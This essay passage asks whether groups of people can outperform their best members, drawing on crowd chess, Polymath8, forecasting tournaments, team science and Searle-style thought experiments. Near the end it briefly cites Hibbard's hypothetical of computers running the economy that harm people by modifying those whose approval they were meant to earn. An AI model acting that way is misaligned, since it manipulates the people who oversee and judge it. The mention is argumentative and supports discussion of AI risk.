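Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about scientific collaboration, reaches the opposite conclusion to Yudkowsky and Miles. In *Kasparov versus the World* he argues that the crowd became stronger than any individual player, and arguably stronger than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak. Later computer analysis gives him some support, since it found that correct play by both sides after move 50, with seven pieces left, would have led to a draw.

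The crowd lost the game on move 54, when it followed Krush and gave up a pawn. The other three official advisers had each recommended a move that would have kept the draw. The crowd had done well for forty moves by trusting Krush, who coordinated the analysis, but that method failed when she was mistaken.

Both sides had help. Many members of the crowd used chess programs, though programs of that period were useless in the final endgame. Kasparov sometimes consulted two assistants, and he admitted afterwards that he had read the crowd's forum during the game, so he could see what his opponents were planning.

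The game also doesn't show whether the crowd met the best-member standard, because Kasparov wasn't a member. The crowd could have played better than any of its members would have alone and still lost to him. The right comparison is with the strongest player on the crowd's side, probably Khalifman, and nobody knows how he would have done alone with two days for each move.

### The later matches

Chess.com revived the format in 2024 for the 25th anniversary. Its coaches offered analysis and commentary (Pinhata, *Chess.com Community And Viswanathan Anand Breaks Record In The Largest Chess Game*), but Anand won quickly (Green, *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*). The English grandmaster Luke McShane blames superficial voting. His example in *End of The World* (McShane, 2024) is the crowd's fourteenth move, which appealed to anyone who didn't look further because it took a pawn, defended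 another and attacked a third point.

The crowd did better against Carlsen in 2025. *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World Match*, Chess.com's preview, had predicted that he would "almost definitely" win, and by a wide margin, but he drew (Michigan Public, 2025; The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*). They played freestyle chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a partly random order, so memorised openings were of little use. The crowd had 24 hours to vote on each move. Its coaches were also more involved than in the previous year, in a style closer to 1999, according to *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World*.

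The crowd nearly gave away a piece on move five, when 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost it. That move fell only 700 votes short of winning the vote, according to the Chess.com reporter TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, wrote under his username in *Magnus Vs. The World Update* (Fischwitsch) that early voters tended to choose whatever attacked something, and that the coaches and regular members then tried to talk later voters out of it. They succeeded on moves five and eight but not on move twelve, when the crowd pushed a pawn against their advice. Carlsen was pleased at first, but later realised that the move was good. The crowd had judged the move better than the coaches, though few of the voters are likely to have seen why it worked.

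Help from chess programs could also explain the draw, since the best ones are now far stronger than Carlsen. Chess.com forbids them in these games but can't monitor 143,000 people. The vote on move five counts against widespread cheating, because the chosen move lost a piece and no program would have recommended it. A few influential members could still have checked their suggestions with a program.

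Even without programs, a draw with Carlsen is not a superhuman result. Chess ratings predict the average score between two players from the difference D between their ratings, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In an earlier game, over 5,000 Chess.com members drew with Anand while he was playing nineteen other opponents. Rensch, in *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, put the usual strength of such crowds above 2650, about the level of the hundredth-best player in the world. Carlsen's rating in ordinary chess was about 2840 in 2025, so a player rated 2650 would score about 25% against him, mostly through draws. One strong grandmaster could therefore have drawn with Carlsen, as the crowd did. Carlsen was also busy winning two tournaments during the opening moves, whereas Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing his 1999 game than any other.

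The match with Rozman makes the estimate of 2650 seem too high. Rozman, known online as GothamChess, is an international master, one rank below grandmaster. A 2650 player would score about 81% against a player rated 2400, the rating usually required for that title. Yet Rozman checkmated the largest crowd. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that Mattson complained that the team discussion couldn't stop most voters from capturing pieces whenever possible. Polgar then beat a smaller crowd, more than a decade after she retired from competition. TarjeiJS quotes her view in *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves* that one strategic mistake in the opening decided the game.

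Fewer people voted on each move than the record numbers suggest. The 508,000 votes in Carlsen's match average about 16,000 a move, or 11% of those who took part, and the proportion in Rozman's match was similar. Different people could vote each day, so one set of voters could start a plan and another could abandon it. Krush's analysis tree had partly solved this problem by recording why the crowd was following a plan.

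The other four games, in which the crowds drew once and lost three times, mostly support Yudkowsky and Miles's claim, at least for crowds that anyone can join. The 1999 game supports it less, since that crowd nearly drew with the best player in the world. But the five games also show that organisation matters more than size, because 50,000 people with a good record of their analysis gave Kasparov more trouble than 225,000 gave Rozman. None of the games tests what a few hundred strong players could do if they trained together for years.

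### Keeping the best of many ideas

Miles has a simple model of why extra people help so little. Each member of a group proposes one idea, and the group keeps the best. The quality of each idea is a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two thirds of ideas then score between 80 and 120. With n people, the average quality of the idea they keep is

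100 + 20 × m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For two people m is 0.56, for a hundred it is 2.51 and for a thousand it is 3.24. The groups therefore average about 111, 150 and 165.

Miles's simulation gives lower figures: 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. These would fit a standard deviation of between 10 and 12, not the 20 he states. His conclusion still holds with the corrected figures. Going from a hundred people to a thousand raises the average best idea from 150 to 165, and all eight billion people alive would raise it only to about 228. A single mind whose ordinary ideas averaged 230 would usually have a better idea than the best of theirs.

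The slow growth in quality depends partly on assuming a bell curve, in which very good ideas are extremely rare. In some fields, a few ideas may be worth far more than the rest. If the chance that an idea is at least x times as good as some minimum were 1 in x², a hundredfold increase in the number of people would make the best idea about ten times as good. The gain in optimisation power is at most log₂ n bits for n people under either distribution, because bits measure how rare a result is, not how valuable.

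The model also overstates how well groups do, for two reasons. First, people's ideas are correlated, since they have read the same books and make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the group gains only 71% as much from adding members as it would if their ideas were uncorrelated. Second, the group must recognise the best idea. If its judgement of each idea contains a random error, it will often choose one that only looks good. The last column below adds an error with a standard deviation of 20, as large as the variation among the ideas.

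| People | Independent ideas, perfect judgement | Correlated ideas, perfect judgement | Correlated ideas, imperfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 191 | 152 |

The correlation and the error are only illustrative. With both included, a thousand people do barely better than five people with independent ideas and perfect judgement, who would average 123.

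When a crowd plays chess, almost all the difficulty is in recognising the best move. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so among 16,000 voters somebody will nearly always propose the best one.

Miles illustrates this with a game of Go from March 2016, in which AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move in their second game surprised the experts, and one commentator thought it was a mistake, but it did much to win the game. The program had estimated that a human player would choose that move about once in 10,000 times. At that rate, about 14 people in a crowd of 143,000 would vote for it, and it would lose to a more conventional move.

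Sometimes a group can test an idea instead of judging it. An engineer who can't tell from the blueprints whether a rocket will explode can launch it and find out, though this is expensive. People can also learn from results, so what a group can recognise can change. Professional Go players studied AlphaGo's games and began to play moves they would once have rejected.

The model's largest gap is that nobody in it improves anyone else's idea. The group's answer is always one member's answer, so on any single problem it can at best equal the best member's. The group beats each member only in the long run, because different people have the best idea on different occasions. In Krush's analysis tree, though, one person proposed a move, another found the strongest reply and a third repaired the original plan, and the result might be a line of play that none of them would have found alone. Nielsen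 and Miles's real disagreement is about how far this kind of building can go, and a model of people who only submit proposals can't settle it.

### A general ability of groups

Chess and Go each test one skill, but in 2010 Anita Woolley and her colleagues looked for a general ability in groups, similar to general intelligence in individuals. They gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Woolley recounts in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* that a single statistical factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for over 40% of the variation in the groups' scores.

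A factor here is one number for each group that predicts its scores on all the tasks as well as possible. Modest correlations between tasks are enough for the first factor to account for 40% of the variation. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, it accounts for 44%. With no correlation, it would still account for 20%, because each of the five factors would have an equal share.

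In a later, online version of the test, groups brainstorm, solve puzzles such as a sudoku with more than one solution, play games in which members' interests conflict, and copy a text into a shared document without typing over one another. Woolley reports that groups score higher when their members are good at reading other people's thoughts and feelings. A moderate variety of thinking styles also helps, but too much makes it hard for members to agree on a strategy.

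Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disputed the factor in 2017. They reanalysed data from the original experiments and several later ones, and concluded that a general factor explained too little of the performance on many of the tasks. They also pointed out that a few groups who hardly tried would do badly at everything, which would create correlations between tasks even if no general ability existed.

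Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, answered in 2021 with pooled data from 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. The larger sample makes it unlikely that the correlations are an accident of one or two experiments. But the sample comes partly from the researchers who proposed the factor, and it doesn't answer Credé and Howardson's point that a real factor can be a weak predictor of performance on any particular task.

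The dispute matters less than it seems for the question of how capable people can become together. The test compares groups only with other groups, so the top-ranked group could still do worse than one of its members would have done alone. The groups also averaged only about four people, and each task was short.

### Ants and people in the same maze

Comparing a group with its members is hard because they usually face different problems. In 2025, Tabea Dreyer and colleagues published a study using a task that works for one person, a crowd and even ants. The solvers had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow doorways, which requires an indirect series of turns. The obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T into the first doorway, is wrong. The researchers scaled the maze and the load to suit the size and number of the solvers.

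The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which cooperate to carry large pieces of food home. They worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about eighty. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of up to 26. Some human groups could talk freely. Others wore masks and glasses and could not speak or gesture, so like the ants they could communicate only by pulling on the load.

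The ants did much better in larger groups. Hardly any single ant solved the puzzle, while groups of seven eventually succeeded about half the time and groups of eighty always did, according to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. No ant understood the maze. In a simulation that closely matched the real ants, each newcomer pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls whichever way the load is already moving. With eighty ants, no individual can change the direction much, so the load slides steadily along a wall until it reaches an opening. This steady motion works as a short-term memory that no single ant has. A small group is more easily diverted and tends to wander or get stuck.

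People, by contrast, did worse in silent groups than alone. Individuals solved the puzzle within 13 attempts about 60% of the time, but silent groups did so only about 17% of the time. Force sensors on the handles showed that a few people pulled first, the load moved in the direction most of them favoured, and everyone else quickly joined in. This amounts to a majority vote on a puzzle whose obvious answer is wrong. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people also gave up their own opinion for the one they expected others to choose, although only a few may have held it.

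Groups that could talk succeeded about 75% of the time, though they were much slower because they discussed each move. That is better than the average individual but unimpressive for six or more people. If two people with a 60% chance each worked on separate copies of the maze, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. The talking groups also did worse than the best individual solvers, and so failed the best-member standard. Dreyer and colleagues infer that such groups tend to follow an informal leader and are poor at choosing the right one. The crowd in Kasparov's game made the same kind of mistake on move 54.

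The participants had no pen and paper, no time to study the problem overnight and no training as a team. A group with all three might have solved the puzzle every time, but its best member might have done so alone.

The large ant groups did far better than any single ant and solved a problem that none of the ants could understand, so they are a real case of a collective that differs in kind from its members. They are weak evidence about whether people can form one, because the ants gained something that people already have. A single ant can't remember a direction for long, and the group supplied that memory. A person can already remember the route, picture the next turn and reject a bad idea before trying it. A human group would have to supply some ability that individual people lack, and in this maze, groups that could talk did only slightly better than one person alone.

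## Large collaborations in mathematics, science and forecasting

Unlike the people in Dreyer's maze, mathematicians who collaborate online have months to think and a written record of everything anyone has tried. Their projects are therefore a good place to look for evidence that organisation can make a group far more capable than its best member.

### Gaps between primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. But in 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by at most 70 million.

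Other mathematicians immediately began to lower Zhang's figure. Within weeks they had organised themselves as Polymath8, an open project led by Terence Tao that worked on blogs and a wiki. Participants recall the project in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014). The project's final record stood for twelve years, until Stadlmann (2026) lowered it slightly in *Bounded gaps between primes*. AI systems soon lowered it much further, according to the Chip.pl news report *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026).

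| Year | Largest possible gap | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70,000,000 | Yitang Zhang, alone |
| 2013 | 4,680 | Polymath8, first phase |
| 2013 | 600 | James Maynard, alone |
| 2014 | 246 | Polymath8, second phase, with Maynard |
| 2026 | 240 | Julia Stadlmann, alone |
| 2026 | 212 | Axiom Math's proving system, using Stadlmann's ideas |
| 2026 | 186 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |

The proofs slide a pattern of k offsets, such as 0, 2 and 6, along the number line. A pattern is called admissible if no prime always divides at least one of the resulting numbers. The pattern 0, 2, 4 is not admissible, because 3 always divides one of the three numbers. Zhang showed that if k is large enough, infinitely many copies of any admissible pattern contain at least two primes. Those primes can't be further apart than the pattern is wide, so mathematicians can lower the record by making the argument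 work for a smaller k or by finding a narrower admissible pattern with the same number of offsets. Zhang needed k = 3,500,000, while the final Polymath record used k = 50.

Polymath8 split this work among five groups. One improved two of Zhang's three estimates of how evenly primes spread out, and another improved the third. A third group combined the estimates, a fourth turned the result into a value of k, and a fifth searched for narrow patterns. Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line because each group passed its improvements straight to the next. For several weeks the record fell daily. People supplied the arguments, while software ran the pattern search and recalculated the record whenever an estimate improved.

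The first phase reduced the bound by a factor of 15,000 in about three months. The write-up ran to 163 pages, and no participant had to absorb all of it during the research. One of them, Wouter Castryck, admitted that he never grasped every detail. But another participant, Emmanuel Kowalski, later checked the whole draft line by line, which shows that one expert could judge the complete answer.

While the group was preparing to submit its paper, Maynard announced a bound of 600. He had meant to avoid competing with the project, but then saw how to fix an idea he had tried months earlier. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently. The new argument didn't need the difficult estimates that the group had spent the summer on, and students could now learn the subject from a 23-page paper, as the survey *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014) points out. Maynard then joined the second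 phase, which lowered the bound from 600 to 246 in about eight months, partly by running a faster version of his calculation on more powerful computers.

The group was very good at improving an argument that somebody had already found. According to the survey, without the group there might have been thousands of separate papers, each making a small improvement. But Zhang and Maynard, each working alone, found the two decisive ideas. Despite its fame, the project had only a dozen or two active participants, and to Kowalski it felt like an ordinary collaboration that anyone could join. Several other Polymath projects stalled after promising starts, so Polymath8 is an unusually favourable example.

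Results from 2026 show that Polymath, a strong group with a good division of labour, had stopped well short of what was possible. Chip.pl reports that Stadlmann worked on her method for about two years, and a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes her result as free of AI. She believed that the method could go further with more computing power, and Axiom Math's system used it to reach a bound of 212 within three days. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that Astra wrote in response to a mathematician's prompts, claims a still lower bound. For gaps that span three primes instead of two, *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) lowered Polymath's bound from 398,130 to 31,140. Lewulis worked alone with AI assistants, one of which suggested a central technique. Most of the Polymath participants had moved on in 2014, so these results don't show what the group could have done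 with twelve more years.

### Twenty-two million implications

Tao launched a much larger project in September 2024, in which more than fifty contributors studied magmas (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, *The Equational Theories Project*, 2025). A magma is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the whole numbers with addition. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for the rule. The contributors took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether every magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions, and they had answered them all by April 2025.

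Most answers followed from others. For example, if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. The contributors needed direct proofs of only 10,657 implications and direct refutations of 586,925, together about 2.7% of the total. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs without human guidance, could establish the positive answers very quickly. Refuting an implication requires a magma that obeys the first law but breaks the second, and computers found many of these by trying small multiplication tables.

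People chose the problem, built the tools and invented new ways to construct magmas when the standard searches failed. Perhaps two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months, and its final proof is more than 4,000 lines of code written by several contributors. Large language models contributed little. They helped to write software for displaying results, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rules that settled every question about what one law implies.

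The figure of 22 million therefore reflects the software more than the group. The task was also easier than the figure suggests, because the answers follow strong patterns. Bolan and colleagues trained a small neural network on a random 0.1% of the answers, and it predicted the rest with 92% accuracy, compared with 63% for always guessing "no".

The project's main organisational advance was a way to combine strangers' work with little effort. Contributors submitted proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Many of the informal proofs contained serious errors, but nobody had to trust a contributor or understand the rest of the project to use a proof that Lean had accepted. In earlier Polymath projects, people had to review and integrate each contribution, which would not have worked at this scale.

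One of the main reasons large groups fail is that they can't recognise their best ideas. A proof checker removes this problem, but only where a machine can confirm the answer, and it doesn't supply the ideas. As Amdahl's law would suggest, extra contributors didn't make the hardest refutation quick, because parts of that work had to be done in sequence.

### What communication costs

Without something like Lean, the cost of keeping people informed rises quickly. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. If each of n people must communicate with every other, the number of links is

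n(n − 1) ÷ 2

since each person has n − 1 colleagues and every link joins two people. Ten people have 45 links and a hundred have 4,950.

Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour talking with each colleague. A team of ten has 355 hours left for the work itself, and a team of 40 has 820, about what 20 people could do if they never had to talk. A team of 60 has only 630. With 81 people, conversation takes up the entire week.

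A hierarchy removes most of the links. A hundred people arranged as one director, nine managers and ten staff under each manager have 99 links instead of 4,950. But a message between staff in different teams must now pass through three other people. If each passes on 90% of what matters, only 73% arrives, and the loss is greater when people have reasons to distort the message, as Chinese officials did with harvest figures. The director also has to understand whatever concerns several teams, so the organisation's plans may again depend on what one person can understand.

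Shared records can also reduce the number of links a large group needs. Fifty people have 1,225 possible links between them, but contributors to the Equational Theories Project mostly needed only one each, to a common store of proofs. Krush's analysis tree served the same purpose for the chess crowd, though people had to judge its contents. A ministry or a company can keep shared records too, but it has no program that can check whether a strategy is correct.

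### Forecasting teams

Forecasters can't check their answers until the outcome is known, but they can then measure exactly how well they did. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, won. Philip Tetlock, one of its leaders, reports the results in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner.

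The tournament used Brier scores, which add up the squared errors over all possible outcomes. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.5. In the first year, roughly the top 2% of volunteers, whom the project named superforecasters, had a collective score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. The project then put them into teams of their own.

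| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Teams and individuals, first year | Teams 23% more accurate |
| Ordinary teams and the combined forecasts of individuals | Teams about 10% more accurate |
| Prediction markets and ordinary teams | Markets about 20% more accurate |
| Superforecaster teams and prediction markets | Teams 15% to 30% more accurate |

In a prediction market, the price of a bet serves as the forecast. The teams in the last row of the table contained selected people and the markets did not, so that row doesn't show that teams are a better method than markets. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues later separated the effect of who took part from the effect of how their forecasts were combined. They found that small, elite crowds beat larger ones, while team forecasts and markets were statistically tied.

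The project's best forecasts came from an algorithm. It averaged people's forecasts, giving more weight to those with good records, and then made the average more extreme, on the theory that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. For example, squaring the odds would raise an average of 70% to 84%. Only one of about 2,800 volunteers, a retired programmer named Doug Lorch, beat the algorithm in the second year, with a score of 0.14.

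Lorch must have had some luck to finish first among so many people, but he had also come fifth the year before. The algorithm is impressive because it beat everyone else, and nobody could have been sure in advance that Lorch would do better. His team may also have helped him. Even so, the combined work of thousands of people did not clearly exceed what one of them achieved. Some events are unpredictable for anyone, which also limits how far a group could outperform an individual.

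AI forecasters have been catching up with the best human groups. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, on a version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. Extending the trend, the institute expected the models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. A single program would then forecast as well as a human group that took years of testing to assemble.

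### Team size and research productivity

Science as a whole gives a much larger sample. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They measured whether later work used a paper in place of what came before it or alongside it. As AcaWiki's *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* sets out, the disruption score is

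D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

In this formula, i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means the paper has completely displaced its sources, and −1 means no later work cites the paper without also citing its sources. If i is 60 and j and k are 20 each, D is 0.4.

Average disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, by about 70 percentile points for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. The sociologist John Walsh wrote in The Conversation that the effect appears even between one person and ten. He suggested that small teams take more chances because their failures cost less money and put fewer careers at risk. Research on prime gaps fits the pattern, since individuals found the new arguments and the group developed them.

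The score has serious weaknesses. A longer reference list tends to raise k, because more works will cite something on it. If the paper in the example had listed more sources, raising k from 20 to 120, D would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.2 with no change in the paper's influence. A low score also doesn't mean that work is unimportant. The 1995 paper in which Wolfgang Ketterle's group reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years earlier, helped win Ketterle a Nobel Prize. It scores −0.58 because later authors who cite it usually cite older work too. Large teams may also choose different problems from small ones, such as confirming a theory with an expensive machine.

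If the finding is right, it counts against large teams more than against large collectives. Evans said in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should back many small, largely disconnected efforts and expect most to fail. A collective of a million people could be organised this way, but it would gain mostly from having more chances to succeed, and that kind of gain grows slowly.

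Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at what the growing number of researchers has achieved. They divide economic growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity, meaning each researcher's contribution to the growth rate, halves about every 13 years across the American economy. Growth continues only because the number of researchers keeps rising.

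That conclusion depends on measuring ideas by percentage growth, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that choice. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies transistor density about a million times. In absolute terms, each researcher now adds tens of thousands of times more transistors per chip than in the 1970s. Both calculations are correct, but the percentage measure is more relevant to a fast takeoff, which would require growth to speed up. The absolute measure shows that organised research can keep producing enormous gains.

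Like the counts of advances per scientist, neither measure distinguishes poor organisation from harder problems. If the problems are harder, even a perfectly organised research community would need more and more researchers to keep growth steady.

### Civilisation as the evidence

Civilisation is perhaps the strongest evidence that people can form a very powerful optimiser. No single person alive could make a computer from raw materials, yet together people make hundreds of millions a year. Grace's stone-age genius illustrates that almost all of this ability comes from shared work and inherited knowledge.

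Other species have already felt the effects. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that wild mammals make up only 4% of the mass of all mammals, and people and their livestock make up the rest. Few people wanted this, and no wild animal could have prevented it. It supports the general argument better than any corporation does, because it shows what happens when a far more powerful process affects others without regard for their interests.

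Larger populations also seem to accumulate more knowledge. The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only about five times as many kinds of tool, which suggests that the variety of tools grows much more slowly than population. Ten islands are a small sample, however, and Hawaii's size may have helped in other ways.

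On a less generous reading, civilisation mostly shows what people can achieve by accumulating knowledge over a very long time. Each generation starts with what earlier ones wrote down or built, makes a few improvements and passes them on. Hardly any of those improvements required a group to think of something that no member could understand. Civilisation also has no agreed goal, and the people and institutions within it spend much of their effort defeating one another in wars and lawsuits. The printing press came thousands of years after writing. If an organisation needed that long to outperform its rivals, they would have many generations to copy or stop it.

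Both readings fit the history but imply different futures. If better organisation caused most of the past gains, another invention as important as writing might make people far more capable again, whereas if the gains came mostly from accumulation, people should expect slow growth to continue. Bostrom's baseline for collective superintelligence already includes civilisation's achievements so far. People would meet his definition if they made a jump comparable to the whole of recorded history within a few decades, but neither the record of large collaborations nor the figures on research productivity show one under way.

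## A population computing a mind by hand

The mathematicians and forecasters in those projects contributed their own ideas. Another way to build a mind out of people would be to use them as the parts of a computer, so that the intelligence comes from the program rather than from their ideas. This is the most literal version of the suggestion that clever organisation could make ordinary people emulate a greater mind. A science-fiction writer and two philosophers described such systems decades before language models existed.

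### The stadium, the nation and the room

*The Game*, a Soviet short story by Anatoly Dneprov (1961), describes a congress at which 1,400 young mathematicians sit in rows in a stadium. Each takes a binary number from a neighbour, does something simple to it and passes on the result. The narrator cuts off everything after the first four digits. A bored student next to him eventually walks out. The next day, the professor in charge reveals that they were acting as the Soviet computer Ural and had translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. One delegation held the dictionary and another the rules of grammar. The translation was perfect except for its last word, which came out as "ekkedt" instead of "effort" because somebody had left early.

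The professor concludes that machines can't think, since the delegates produced a translation without understanding what they were doing. One student objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts, because many neurons produce a thought together. The professor asks whether the air above the stadium was full of "superthoughts", and the student sits down. But the professor's question ridicules the idea without refuting it, and philosophers still defend a version of the student's objection.

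Ned Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, argues against functionalism, the theory that a state is pain because of the role it plays between inputs, outputs and other mental states. He imagines a long table that describes how you behave. Each line lists a current state and an input, followed by an output and the next state. For example, if the state is G and input 17 arrives, the output is 191 and the next state is M. Block gives each line to one person in China, which then had about a billion inhabitants. These people communicate by radio, satellites display the current state, and for an hour the whole country controls an artificial body just as your brain would control yours. Functionalism implies that this system would feel pain when you would. Block finds that absurd, and he thinks functionalists should give a reason to believe it.

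In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines a single man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with an English rule book for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. The usual reply, like the student's objection in Dneprov's story, is that the man is only one part of a system and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In Scientific American in 1990, Searle extended the example to a gym full of people who act as the nodes of a neural network.

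### Steering without understanding

Each of these arguments assumes that the system performs as well as a computer or a person would. The stadium translates the sentence, the artificial body behaves like yours, and the man in the room gives perfect answers. The dispute is about whether anything in the system understands or feels. Someone can therefore agree with Searle completely and still think the room could be dangerous.

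In one of Searle's own variations, some of the incoming symbols come from a robot's camera and some of the outgoing ones move its arms and legs, without the man's knowledge. Searle concludes that neither the man nor the robot understands anything, but the robot still walks about. Similarly, if the outgoing symbols were instructions to a bank, the bank would transfer the money whether or not anyone in the room understood them.

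Searle nevertheless denied that superintelligent computers could be a danger in themselves. Reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, he wrote that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He accepted that an unconscious computer could fly aircraft and win at chess, but thought a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, which requires consciousness. Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, replied that Searle was wrong because the danger lies in what a system does. Computers that ran the world economy could do great harm without malice, for example by modifying the people whose approval they were supposed to earn. A contributor to *Searle vs Bostrom*, an online discussion of the review, objected that Searle relied on comparing a spell-checker with human thought, which can't show what all computer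 programs lack.

Hibbard is right about the general argument for AI risk, which requires only a process that reliably pushes outcomes towards its goals. Consciousness matters a great deal for how people should treat such a process, but not for whether it could defeat them.

### Why people can run any program in principle

When Alan Turing explained digital computers to philosophers in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), "computer" was still also a job title. A human computer followed fixed rules from a book, with no authority to deviate from them, and wrote the intermediate results on paper. Turing described the digital computer as a machine meant to carry out any operation that such a person could. He also pointed out that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer used only wheels and cards, so electricity can't be essential to computing.

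Logicians call a method effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, gives the result in a finite number of steps when followed without error, and requires no insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* adds that a person must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only pencil and paper. The thesis holds that a simple idealised computer, called a Turing machine, can carry out every effective method. Running a computer's program by hand relies on the reverse, that people can carry out whatever such a machine can, which is much easier to accept. A program is a finite list of exact instructions, so people with enough paper and time will get the same output as a machine if they make no mistakes. If the program makes random choices, as language models usually do when they pick the next word, people can throw dice.

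Paul and Patricia Churchland explain in Scientific American why the thesis encouraged early AI researchers. Nobody knows which function produces a conscious person's behaviour, but if it is effective, a suitable machine could compute it, and so could people. Existing AI systems already meet this condition, because computers run them.

The number of people required depends on how they divide the work. The Churchlands objected to Block that a billion people would be far too few. According to Erdinç Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they put the minimum at 10^30,000,000. The number is this large because Block's table needs a separate line for every combination of state and input, and a hundred million signals that can each be on or off have about 10^30,000,000 combinations. But people don't need a line for every combination if they calculate each response as needed.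 Language models work this way, which is why one can fit in a data centre.

Turing claimed that, "considerations of speed apart", one digital computer can do the work of any other. But people computing with pencils would be enormously slower than an electronic computer.

### Eight billion people and one language model

Mistral, a French AI company, says its model Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. These are the numbers the model uses to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Roughly speaking, the model multiplies each of them by another number and adds the result to a running total.

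Suppose that everyone on Earth, infants included, does one multiply-and-add every ten seconds, day and night, and that messages arrive instantly. Ten seconds is fast for multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper. Eight billion people would then do 800 million multiply-and-adds a second, so the time per token would be

49 billion ÷ 800 million per second ≈ 61 seconds

This is a figure for throughput, and people could achieve it only by working on more than a thousand conversations at once. In a single conversation nearly everybody would be waiting for somebody else, because the model needs each token before it can start the next. It also has to work through its layers in order. Assume that it has 80 layers, and that each requires six matrix products in succession. A matrix product combines a list of numbers with a grid of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of thousands of products.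 People could do all the multiplications at once and then add the products in pairs, halving how many remain each time. Fourteen rounds of addition are enough for 16,384 products, which makes 15 steps with the multiplication. The latency for one token is then

80 layers × 6 products × 15 steps × 10 seconds = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

An answer of 500 tokens, about a page of text, would take nearly 14 months. More people wouldn't speed this up, because each step already has as many as it can use.

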